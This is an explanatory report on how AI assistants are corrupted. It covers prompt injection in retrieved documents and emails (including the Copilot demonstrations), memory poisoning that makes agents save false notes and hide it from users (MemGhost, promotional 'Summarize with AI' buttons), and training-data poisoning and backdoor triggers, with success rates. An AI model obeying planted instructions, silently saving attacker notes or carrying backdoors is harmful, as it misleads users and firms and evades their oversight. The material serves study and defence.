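Once the model reads C's passage, C can influence the answer in two ways. The passage can contain false content, such as a claim that B's payroll system failed three times last year, which works if the model accepts it as evidence. Or it can instruct the model to leave B out of the comparison, which works if the model obeys and, unlike the false content, counts as indirect prompt injection.

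A false claim looks like any other sentence in a sales document, so someone has to check the facts to catch it. An instruction addressed to an AI looks odd in a brochure, so C would want to hide it from people, for example in parts of a web page that browsers do not display but software still extracts.

A model can obey instructions planted in a document because data and instructions reach it through the same channel. Developers can put labels around retrieved passages and train the model to treat labelled text only as reference material. But the labels are part of the same sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) as everything else, and the trained behavior sometimes fails. Databases have a firmer protection against SQL injection, which ordinary language models lack. A website can send the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database will never run the text as a command.

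An injected instruction still has to be retrieved before it can affect the model's answer. Many early demonstrations skipped this step by giving the instruction directly to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary injected instructions in 11 document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved them. They then added a short prefix, sometimes only ten tokens long. An automated search tried many random prefixes, kept those that scored closest to the target question and generated more like them. With a suitable prefix, the software retrieved the instruction almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per question. The attacker needed access to the embedding model but not to the document store.

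Chang and colleagues report that putting a copy of the question in front of an injected command helped the attack only a little, although the same trick worked very well in PoisonedRAG. This is probably because PoisonedRAG's passages were already about the question, while an injected command is usually about something else.

Newer models resist crude instructions fairly well, but in one test false content misled them far more often. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten web results with planted ones. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the attacker's product. Averaged over the models, instructions hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3 per cent of cases. One page posing as an authoritative institution worked in 14.2 per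 cent, three seemingly independent sources that agreed in 24.8 per cent, and three that cited each other in 37.2 per cent.

The instructions in that experiment were fixed in advance, but a determined attacker would keep trying new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some attempts succeeded against every model. Supplier C submits only one bid, but it can practise on a rented copy of the same model first.

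### Two demonstrations on Microsoft Copilot

In 2024, two groups demonstrated such attacks on Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's emails and documents. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up a fictional clothing company whose shared drive held a genuine report of rising jacket sales. An employee with a grudge added a fake report of falling sales. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, and the contradiction would have made most readers suspicious.

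The employee then added a line to the fake report telling Copilot to prioritize it over all other documents. Copilot then reported only the false figures and did not mention the genuine report. The line worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document. Another instruction stopped Copilot from linking to the fake report, so the director could not see who had written it. The employee had no access to the director's other files and needed only permission to save a document where the director and Copilot could read it.

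False content alone failed in the experiment but worked once an instruction was added, which separates the two mechanisms, though they can overlap. Some of the lines that RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested described the fake report as the most recent and other information as outdated, much like the discrediting passage in Korn's experiment. A model may follow such a line as an order or accept it as a fact about the documents, with the same result.

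Deleting the fake report did not immediately solve the problem. Copilot worked from a stored index, and for a time it went on using the deleted report and linking to a page that no longer existed. The false figures could also spread if someone saved Copilot's answer as a new document, which Copilot could then retrieve as a source. (An assistant with saved memory creates a further way for errors to persist.)

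Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, gave the other demonstration at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* describes how hidden code in an email can give the recipient's Copilot instructions that lead it to produce false output. In one case, the email changed the bank details that Copilot reported. An employee who asks Copilot where to send a supplier's payment could then pay the attacker.

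PaymentsJournal reports that Bargury mostly used Copilot as intended while feeding it misinformation and misleading instructions. According to Fortune (2024), several of the attacks shown at the conference required prior access to someone's email account. The bank-details attack began with an email to the victim, which anyone with the address can send, but it was a stage demonstration with no success rate given.

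It is unclear how far Microsoft has fixed these weaknesses. In 2025 it fixed a related one, known as EchoLeak, which let a malicious email extract sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Such a fix can block one route of attack, but the model still receives emails and instructions in one sequence. Hidden instructions had a low success rate in Chen and colleagues' test, which suggests that simple versions of the 2024 attacks would often fail against newer models, but the test did not include Copilot.

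### What limits these attacks

An attacker has to anticipate the question, but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success on the smallest store fell only from 97 to 87 per cent. Conversations are harder to attack because the software may rewrite the latest question in light of everything before it. Zhang and colleagues found lower success rates there. In a small store, the attacker may not need to know the question at all. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes planted rules that ranked highly for every type of question in a store of 60 rules. Supplier C can safely assume that a buyer will ask about price, security and reliability.

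Competing sources are a stronger obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to the store, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62 per cent to 11 and then 3. The success rate of the best of the 13 attacks they tested fell from 88 per cent to 50 and then 20. In Chen and colleagues' web test, success rose with the number of distinct sources that agreed with the attacker, but repeating the same source made no difference. C would therefore do better with three different-looking websites than with one page copied three times.

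Many business questions have few competing sources. Thousands of pages give the capital of France, but perhaps only one document records how often a particular company's payroll system failed last year. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that planting documents works when evidence is so scarce that one plausible document makes up a large share of it. Each planted document in the study took 30 to 60 minutes to write and could affect every agent that retrieved it.

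Access rights limit who can plant a document and who will see its effects. The employee in ConfusedPilot needed write access to a shared drive, and an outsider would first have to gain access or persuade someone to upload a file. Copilot also had to be able to retrieve the document for the director, so a file in a private folder would have had no effect. But companies routinely bring in outside text. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation, third-party imports and public web pages as entry points. A bid is another, and in C's case the firm itself will upload it to the store.

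The last obstacle to an attack is the model's resistance to planted claims, which varies widely. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4 per cent of cases, and in 73 per cent when three planted sources agreed. A firm that rents its assistant may not know which model the assistant runs on or when the vendor switches models.

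AI models that usually reject obvious forgeries can still accept more convincing ones. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested this on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models treated planted records as genuine in 15 to 32 per cent of trials when the records had visible warning signs, such as a wrong file extension. They did so almost every time when the records followed normal naming conventions and cited a recognised security organisation.

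Too much scepticism also causes errors. In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-on "skills" for AI agents, some of them fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the main test, rejected a genuine agent platform in 8 of 10 cases with no planted material. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted almost as well in the main test, but it and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several planted sources supported them.

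## How can one message corrupt an assistant's later answers?

In memory poisoning, an attacker uses a message to make an assistant save a false fact or preference. The saved note can then affect later conversations, even if nobody opens the message again. A planted document, by contrast, can influence an answer only if the software retrieves it for that question.

Suppose in March an employee of the firm reads an article about payroll tax on supplier C's blog and clicks a button that offers an AI summary. The summary is accurate and useful, but the button also makes the assistant save a note that the employee trusts C on payroll matters. By June the employee has forgotten the article and asks the assistant to compare A, B and C.

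### What an assistant saves and how it comes back

Microsoft's security researchers report in a February 2026 study of memory poisoning that assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT can remember preferences (a favourite format for reports), context (past projects and key contacts) and standing instructions (always cite sources). Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that some agents also save a record of how they completed a task, or turn it into a procedure to reuse.

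Either the model or a separate program decides what to save. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model itself calls a save function during the conversation, according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). With Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, a separate program reads the conversation and picks what to keep. Coding agents differ in the same way. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined their source code and found that the model chooses what to save in Google's Gemini CLI, while a background process extracts memories in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

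An assistant can save information to memory without the user asking it to. The system prompt may instruct the model to save whatever seems relevant, and some agents also write to memory when the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long. Dash and colleagues point out that systems typically have no check between the decision to save something and the saving.

Saved notes return to the model as text in a later prompt. Some assistants include every note in every prompt. Others search for the notes most similar to the new question, much as a retrieval-augmented system searches documents. Still others have a second model choose the relevant notes. Hermes, an open-source personal agent, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. In the laboratory set-up of *The Memory Trap* (2026), the note appears as a message from the user, under a heading that identifies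 it as the assistant's memory.

### How C's claim becomes the employee's preference

When an assistant reads C's blog, it can recognise that a supplier is writing about itself. But the saved note may record only that the employee trusts C on payroll, without the web address, the date or the fact that C wrote it. In June the note appears alongside the employee's real preferences, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

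A false preference is also harder to contradict than a false fact. If C claims that B's system failed three times last year, other documents may show otherwise, but bids and reviews don't record whether this employee trusts C. An assistant is supposed to respect its user's preferences, so favouring C looks like good service. Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned memories worked best when they resembled this kind of useful background, because the model could act on them while seeming to do what the user had asked.

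The note also doesn't compete with the bids for one of the five places in the retrieved text, although some systems select which notes to load. Pulipaka and colleagues used a second model to make that selection, and measured how often a poisoned note about the user's preferences or the assistant's conduct came back in a new conversation. That model picked the poisoned note in 90 to 95 per cent of cases when the new question was on a related subject, but in only 3 to 8 per cent when it was unrelated. Once loaded for a related question, the note influenced the conversation in 42 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 85 per cent with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the rates for four other models fell in between.

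This selectivity helps C. A note about payroll will rarely affect the emails and travel plans that the employee asks for in April and May, so the employee is unlikely to notice it before June.

The researchers also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the attacks can also work on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

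### Companies that ask to be remembered

C's button is modelled on real ones. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember the company favourably. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and came from more than a dozen industries, such as finance, health and legal services.

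The method uses web links that contain a ready-written prompt. Most big assistants accept these links, and the prompt appears in the message box when the user follows one. The prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, often for future conversations. The most aggressive prompts put a whole paragraph of sales copy into the assistant's memory.

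The link puts the instruction into the user's own message, unlike an indirect prompt injection, so labelling outside documents as untrusted would not help. Users can see the prompt in the full address by hovering over the button, but few people read a long web address before clicking.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank highly in search results. Such a button is an integrity attack in the sense used here, because the reader asked only for a summary and the extra instruction is there to bias later answers. A marketing department can install one without thinking of it as an attack.

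The study shows that companies are trying this, but it doesn't measure how well it works. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any later recommendation or purchase changed. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that Copilot no longer showed several behaviours people had reported earlier. The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not emails or buttons, and it leaves out any button whose link nobody emailed.

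Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented example, in which a finance chief clicks such a button and weeks later commits millions to the cloud supplier the button promoted. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", which is true of the links but not of the finance chief or the supplier.

### MemGhost: one email, three conditions

Unlike a button, a malicious email doesn't need anyone to click it, only an agent that reads the inbox. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a single email could poison the memory of a personal agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that handles email, calendars and files. In their test, the attacker cannot see the agent, doesn't know which model it runs on, and gets only one try.

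For the attack to succeed, the agent must save the false memory, and its reply must contain no warning, no mention of a saved note and no trace of the false claim. The memory must then change what the agent does in a later session, when the email is no longer in its context.

The researchers built WhisperBench, a set of 108 test cases. Each case has an inbox with one malicious email among harmless ones, a false memory to plant, and an ordinary question to ask in a later session. The false memories include facts and preferences, and could cause harms ranging from financial loss to danger to health.

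They then trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the malicious emails. During training, the emails went to a simulated agent, and another model scored each attempt on how well the agent had saved the memory and how little its reply revealed about doing so. They used 52 of the cases for training, and the results come from the other 56.

The table gives success rates in per cent. In the first four columns of figures, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule. In the last column, a user had asked it to go through the email. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, and the others ran in OpenClaw.

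| Model | Saved | Hidden | Used later | All three | All three, when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4 | 100 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 48.2 |

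With GPT-5.4, the agent saved the false memory in 96.4 per cent of cases, but the whole attack worked in 87.5 per cent (49 of 56). When a user was waiting for a reply, the whole attack worked in 75 per cent.

Scheduled checks are easier to exploit because the agent often sends the user no message. When it does reply, the reply can expose the attack. When responding to a user's request, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2 per cent of cases, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4 per cent because the model tended to include its reasoning in the reply. When the user told the GPT-5.4 agent in OpenClaw to report what it had checked and done, the full attack succeeded in 1.8 per cent of cases, down from 75 per cent. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9 per cent of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the memory.

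Handwritten emails that simply told the agent to save something and keep quiet did much worse. They never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save a memory, although with Grok 4.1 Fast the plainest of them met all three conditions in 78.6 per cent of scheduled checks. Sonnet 4.6 also never recommended the attacker's product in Chen and colleagues' web test. The trained emails' 71.4 per cent success rate against it suggests that resistance to planted web pages does not guarantee resistance to an email trained for this purpose.

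Two design choices probably raise the reported rates. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. The "used later" rates therefore describe memories already known to work at least once, and an arbitrary false memory would likely have less effect. The test also begins with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could have stopped it, though email from a supplier the firm already corresponds with would usually get past one anyway.

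### Why some memories are easier to poison

The MemGhost tests varied the model more than the memory design. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) compares five memory designs, each with four models. The paper's attack, GhostWriter, uses emails and calendar invitations that contain a plausible false claim, such as that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the false address and later sends confidential mail to the attacker.

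Across all combinations, the agents saved the malicious content about 98 per cent of the time, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60 per cent of tests. Getting the content saved takes little persuasion, because most of these agents save something from every interaction.

The exceptions were Mem0 and a system called ExpeL, which rewrite what they read before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's claim. ExpeL also had the lowest rates of later influence, from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks and uses them as examples, while the other designs treat memories as facts. But ExpeL is not safer in general. When Torres and colleagues tried an ordinary prompt injection instead, it followed the injected instructions 92 per cent of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

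Dash and colleagues isolated the effect of design more cleanly by running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in both OpenClaw and Hermes. Their test set, MPBench, has 3,240 cases and six kinds of attack. Averaged over these, Hermes saved the malicious content in 66.67 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25 per cent. Saved content influenced a later session in 64.70 per cent of cases on Hermes and 17.40 per cent on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent for Hermes and 5 per cent for OpenClaw.

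The main reasons are that Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, uses its memory only when the model starts a search. The gap was widest for false facts presented as ordinary information with no instruction to save them, of which Hermes saved 64.5 per cent and OpenClaw 8.33 per cent. Hermes also condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and the condensing step treats repetition as a sign of importance. Attacks that repeated a claim got it saved in 85.17 per cent of cases. Supplier C could therefore gain from repeating a claim in several emails, although repeating one source made no difference in Chen and colleagues' web test.

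These habits also make an assistant useful. An employee who has to repeat their preferences every morning will want an agent that saves more and looks things up without being told.

OpenClaw's caution did not protect it against MemGhost. In scheduled checks with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded slightly more often on OpenClaw (87.5 per cent) than on Hermes (82.1 per cent). The two studies used different models and cases, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason is that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues rewarded MemGhost for getting its claim into the files that OpenClaw loads in every session, so the agent reads the claim without having to search for it. Careful design seems to stop many standard attacks, but far fewer that an attacker has practised against a similar agent.

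### How long a poisoned note lasts

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a malicious note is in place. The researchers used Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that keep instructions and notes in ordinary text files. In early trials, outside content did not easily get the agents to overwrite these files. That fits the failure of the handwritten emails in the MemGhost study, but the researchers give no success rate and did not train an attack to overwrite the files.

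The researchers therefore put the malicious text into the files themselves. One rule was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. They ran ten trials per model. In each trial, they asked the agent a question about everyday spending, gave it an unrelated finance task, and then asked the spending question again.

| Model | Recommended the card the first time | Rule still in the file after three sessions |
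|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% |

Opus 4.7 never recommended the card. It typically identified the rule as a likely injection, warned the user and offered to delete it, but did not change the file until the user answered. A less resistant model that opened the same file later would still find the rule. This can easily happen when a firm switches to a cheaper model or lets several agents share one set of notes.

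With ten trials per model, small differences mean little. The rule was also easy to spot, since it was worded as a command and contradicted a policy of brand neutrality elsewhere in the files. A note that merely recorded the employee's trust in C would be harder to spot. An attacker could even avoid naming C. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases and found that notes that look harmless individually can mislead an agent when it retrieves them together. For example, an attacker might plant one note that the firm wants a payroll provider with a local office, and another that this matters more than price. If only C has a local office, the two notes favour C, and an employee who looks through the saved memories will probably see nothing wrong.

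None of these experiments covered a period as long as March to June. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they did not test how memories fade or merge over weeks of use, and Torres and colleagues gave their agents a simulated history of only five days. Over three months, newer notes might replace the one about C, or the software might drop it when condensing its notes. It might instead merge with genuine payroll notes and become harder to pick out.

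The hiding rates also cover only the session in which the agent reads the email. In June, the assistant might explain that it ranked C first because the employee trusts C. If the employee had never said so, they would have good reason to check the saved memories. If the assistant doesn't explain the ranking, the employee sees only a comparison with C at the top.

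## How can poisoned training data skew a model's predictions and advice?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the attacker wants. This changes the model itself, which planted documents and saved notes do not. The effect is easiest to understand in predictive models, such as those that score loan applications.

### A loan model with 250 false records

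Suppose a lender accepts self-employed applicants in one region only if fewer than 7 per cent of past loans to that group ended in default. Its records contain 1,000 such loans, of which 80, or 8 per cent, ended in default, so it turns these applicants down. An attacker then inserts 250 fabricated loans, all marked as repaid. The recorded default rate falls to 80 / 1,250 = 6.4 per cent, and the lender starts approving loans it should refuse.

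The table compares this with two other cases.

| Change to the records | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 250 fabricated repaid loans | 1,250 | 80 | 6.4% |
| 11 real defaults changed to "repaid" | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |
| 250 fabricated repaid loans in a segment ten times as large | 10,250 | 800 | 7.8% |

A real credit-scoring model weighs many factors instead of computing one average. But it also learns from how often similar borrowers defaulted, so false records push its predictions in the same direction.

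The lender is unlikely to notice the distortion in its overall figures. If it has 100,000 loans and 5,000 defaults, the fabricated records lower the total default rate from 5.00 to 4.99 per cent. New loans correct the error slowly. If 8 per cent of the newly approved borrowers default, the segment's recorded rate gets back to 7 per cent only after 750 more loans, 60 of which have defaulted.

### Flipped labels, targeted poisoning and backdoors

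Changing "default" to "repaid" is label flipping, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines as altering training labels while leaving the rest of the data alone. Getting the segment under the limit takes 11 flipped labels or 143 fabricated loans, so someone who can edit the lender's existing records has much less to do than someone who can only add new ones.

Flipping labels at random mostly reduces a model's overall accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. With 20 per cent flipped, logistic regression, a simple method that many credit scores use, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points at any rate tested.

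A firm that tracks accuracy would probably notice a 7-point drop, but accuracy is a poor guide when the important cases are rare. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels. The share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88 to 47 per cent. If 2 per cent of a firm's claims are fraudulent, the extra missed frauds amount to only 0.8 per cent of all claims.

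An attacker who wants a particular result will target one group, as in the loan example. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes doing this by adding training examples that resemble members of the group but carry the wrong label. The more distinct the group is from the rest of the data, the less the attack affects the model's other predictions.

Added records can skew a model even when they are all accurate. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) describes clean-label poisoning, in which every added example is correct but the collection is lopsided. For example, a ring of borrowers could take out 250 small loans, repay them all and then apply for large ones. An auditor checking those records would find nothing wrong with any of them.

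A backdoor is narrower still, because it affects the model's output only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker could give every fabricated loan the same unusual amount, so that the model learns to associate that amount with repayment, and later apply for that sum. Other applicants would get normal decisions, and a test on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor. *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites a face-recognition experiment by Kutbi in which small patterns added to a few training images gave nearly 100 per cent attack success, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images.

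### The 250-document study

Language models learn from far more data than any lender's records contain. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times.

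Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

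The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were just as effective in the largest model, where they made up 0.00016 per cent of the standard training text, as in the smallest, where they made up 0.0035 per cent.

This is probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no amount of clean text contradicts the attacker's rule about what follows it. In the loan example, however, every genuine record bears on the same question as the fabricated ones, which is why 250 fabricated loans fail in the larger segment. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

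The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish would not help supplier C, and under NIST's definitions it is an availability problem. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Additional clean training did weaken a similar backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The study shows that a small, fixed number of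 documents can teach a model a simple rule, but not that 250 web pages can make it recommend C.

### False medical advice

A study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, deals more directly with corrupted advice. The researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work. They had an AI system write false medical articles and added them to the collection. TechSpot reports that the articles covered topics including general medicine and neurosurgery.

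The attack needed very little material. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers say they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent. The misinformation took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

An increase of 4.8 per cent is modest, and most of the model's answers would be no more harmful than before. But a patient can get the bad advice by asking an ordinary question, without any trigger, and the standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls comprehensive expert review of training text before use impractical and prohibitively expensive.

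The researchers had more success when they compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. A firm choosing a payroll supplier would find this hard to copy, since no reference database records which supplier is most reliable.

### Planting a preference or a false fact

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could make a model favour one company over its rival. Their text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They then took pairs of passages that differed only in which company they praised, and measured how often the model gave the attacker's version the higher probability. A neutral model would do so about half the time.

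In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text raised this figure from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. The researchers then gave the model clean instruction tuning, which uses example conversations to teach it to behave like an assistant, and the figure fell to 54.0 per cent. An unpoisoned model with the same tuning scored 51.3 per cent. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the planted effect, and the largest kept less than 15 per cent. This is good news for C's competitors, but even the largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards.

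Training can instil specific false facts more firmly, but these do not always produce the decision an attacker wants. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as Berlin being the capital of France. In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested how the poisoning affected a decision. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with poisoned models than with models trained on true statements. But its accuracy fell by as much as 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to some third city. Similarly, if a model learned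 from C's web pages that B had lost customer data, the firm might choose A, which would harm B and the firm without helping C.

Correcting the facts did not always repair the decisions. In one set of runs, the researchers replaced true statements in the training data with false ones, then trained the model further on the true ones. It ranked the right capital higher in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program's accuracy was 10.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Unpoisoned models given the same extra training reached 88.4 per cent. When the training data had contained both the true and the false statements, which is closer to how the web works, accuracy after correction was 82.7 per cent.

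The researchers also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other 8.

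### Later training and model size

Instruction tuning removed most of the planted brand preference, but a backdoor can survive more extensive training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters. They then turned the models into agents through three stages of clean training, using example answers, human preferences and practice on tasks that software can check. The backdoor still made an agent run a command the attacker chose.

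One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. With this trigger, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A rare string of symbols was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent for the largest agent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests and almost never ran the command without a trigger.

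This took about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time with 500,000 tokens, close to the number in those documents.

The backdoor therefore grew stronger with model size, while the brand preference faded. This may be because instruction tuning never includes the trigger but does include many ordinary questions and answers, which can change how a model compares two companies. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether this is the reason.

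Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by fine-tuning 24 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend, and the evidence on backdoors was inconclusive. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, similarly found that random poison damaged the general quality of larger models more than that of smaller ones.

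These results are compatible with the finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any size. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text. The extra clean text may roughly offset a larger model's faster learning. Neither study suggests that renting a bigger model protects a firm from poisoning.

### How poisoned data gets in

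**Public web pages.** Anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect, and the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites already does so on a large scale. An attacker can also post comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the developer's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 per cent, so getting 250 poisoned documents into a model's training data would require trying roughly 190,000 pages. A program that posts comments automatically could do that, but the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would stop some of the comments.

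In one reported real case, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety rules.

**Fine-tuning data.** Developers often buy example answers from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate or bribe, though Souly and colleagues say the practicality of such an attack is less well studied. A firm can also poison its own model by accident. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a dataset containing a small share of slanted political commentary, both models became markedly biased. The experiment simulated a company that chose its training articles carelessly.

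Systems that learn from ratings, clicks or purchases accept training data from anyone with an account. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes an attack on a system that recommends cloud services, in which forged user activity more than doubled how often the promoted services reached the top 50. Regular retraining also lets an attacker corrupt a model gradually. The survey cites a simulation in which an attacker added a few bad records at each update. The error rate was 0.73 per cent after ten updates and 30 per cent after fifteen. A firm that compares each new model only with the previous one could miss the early stages of such an attack.

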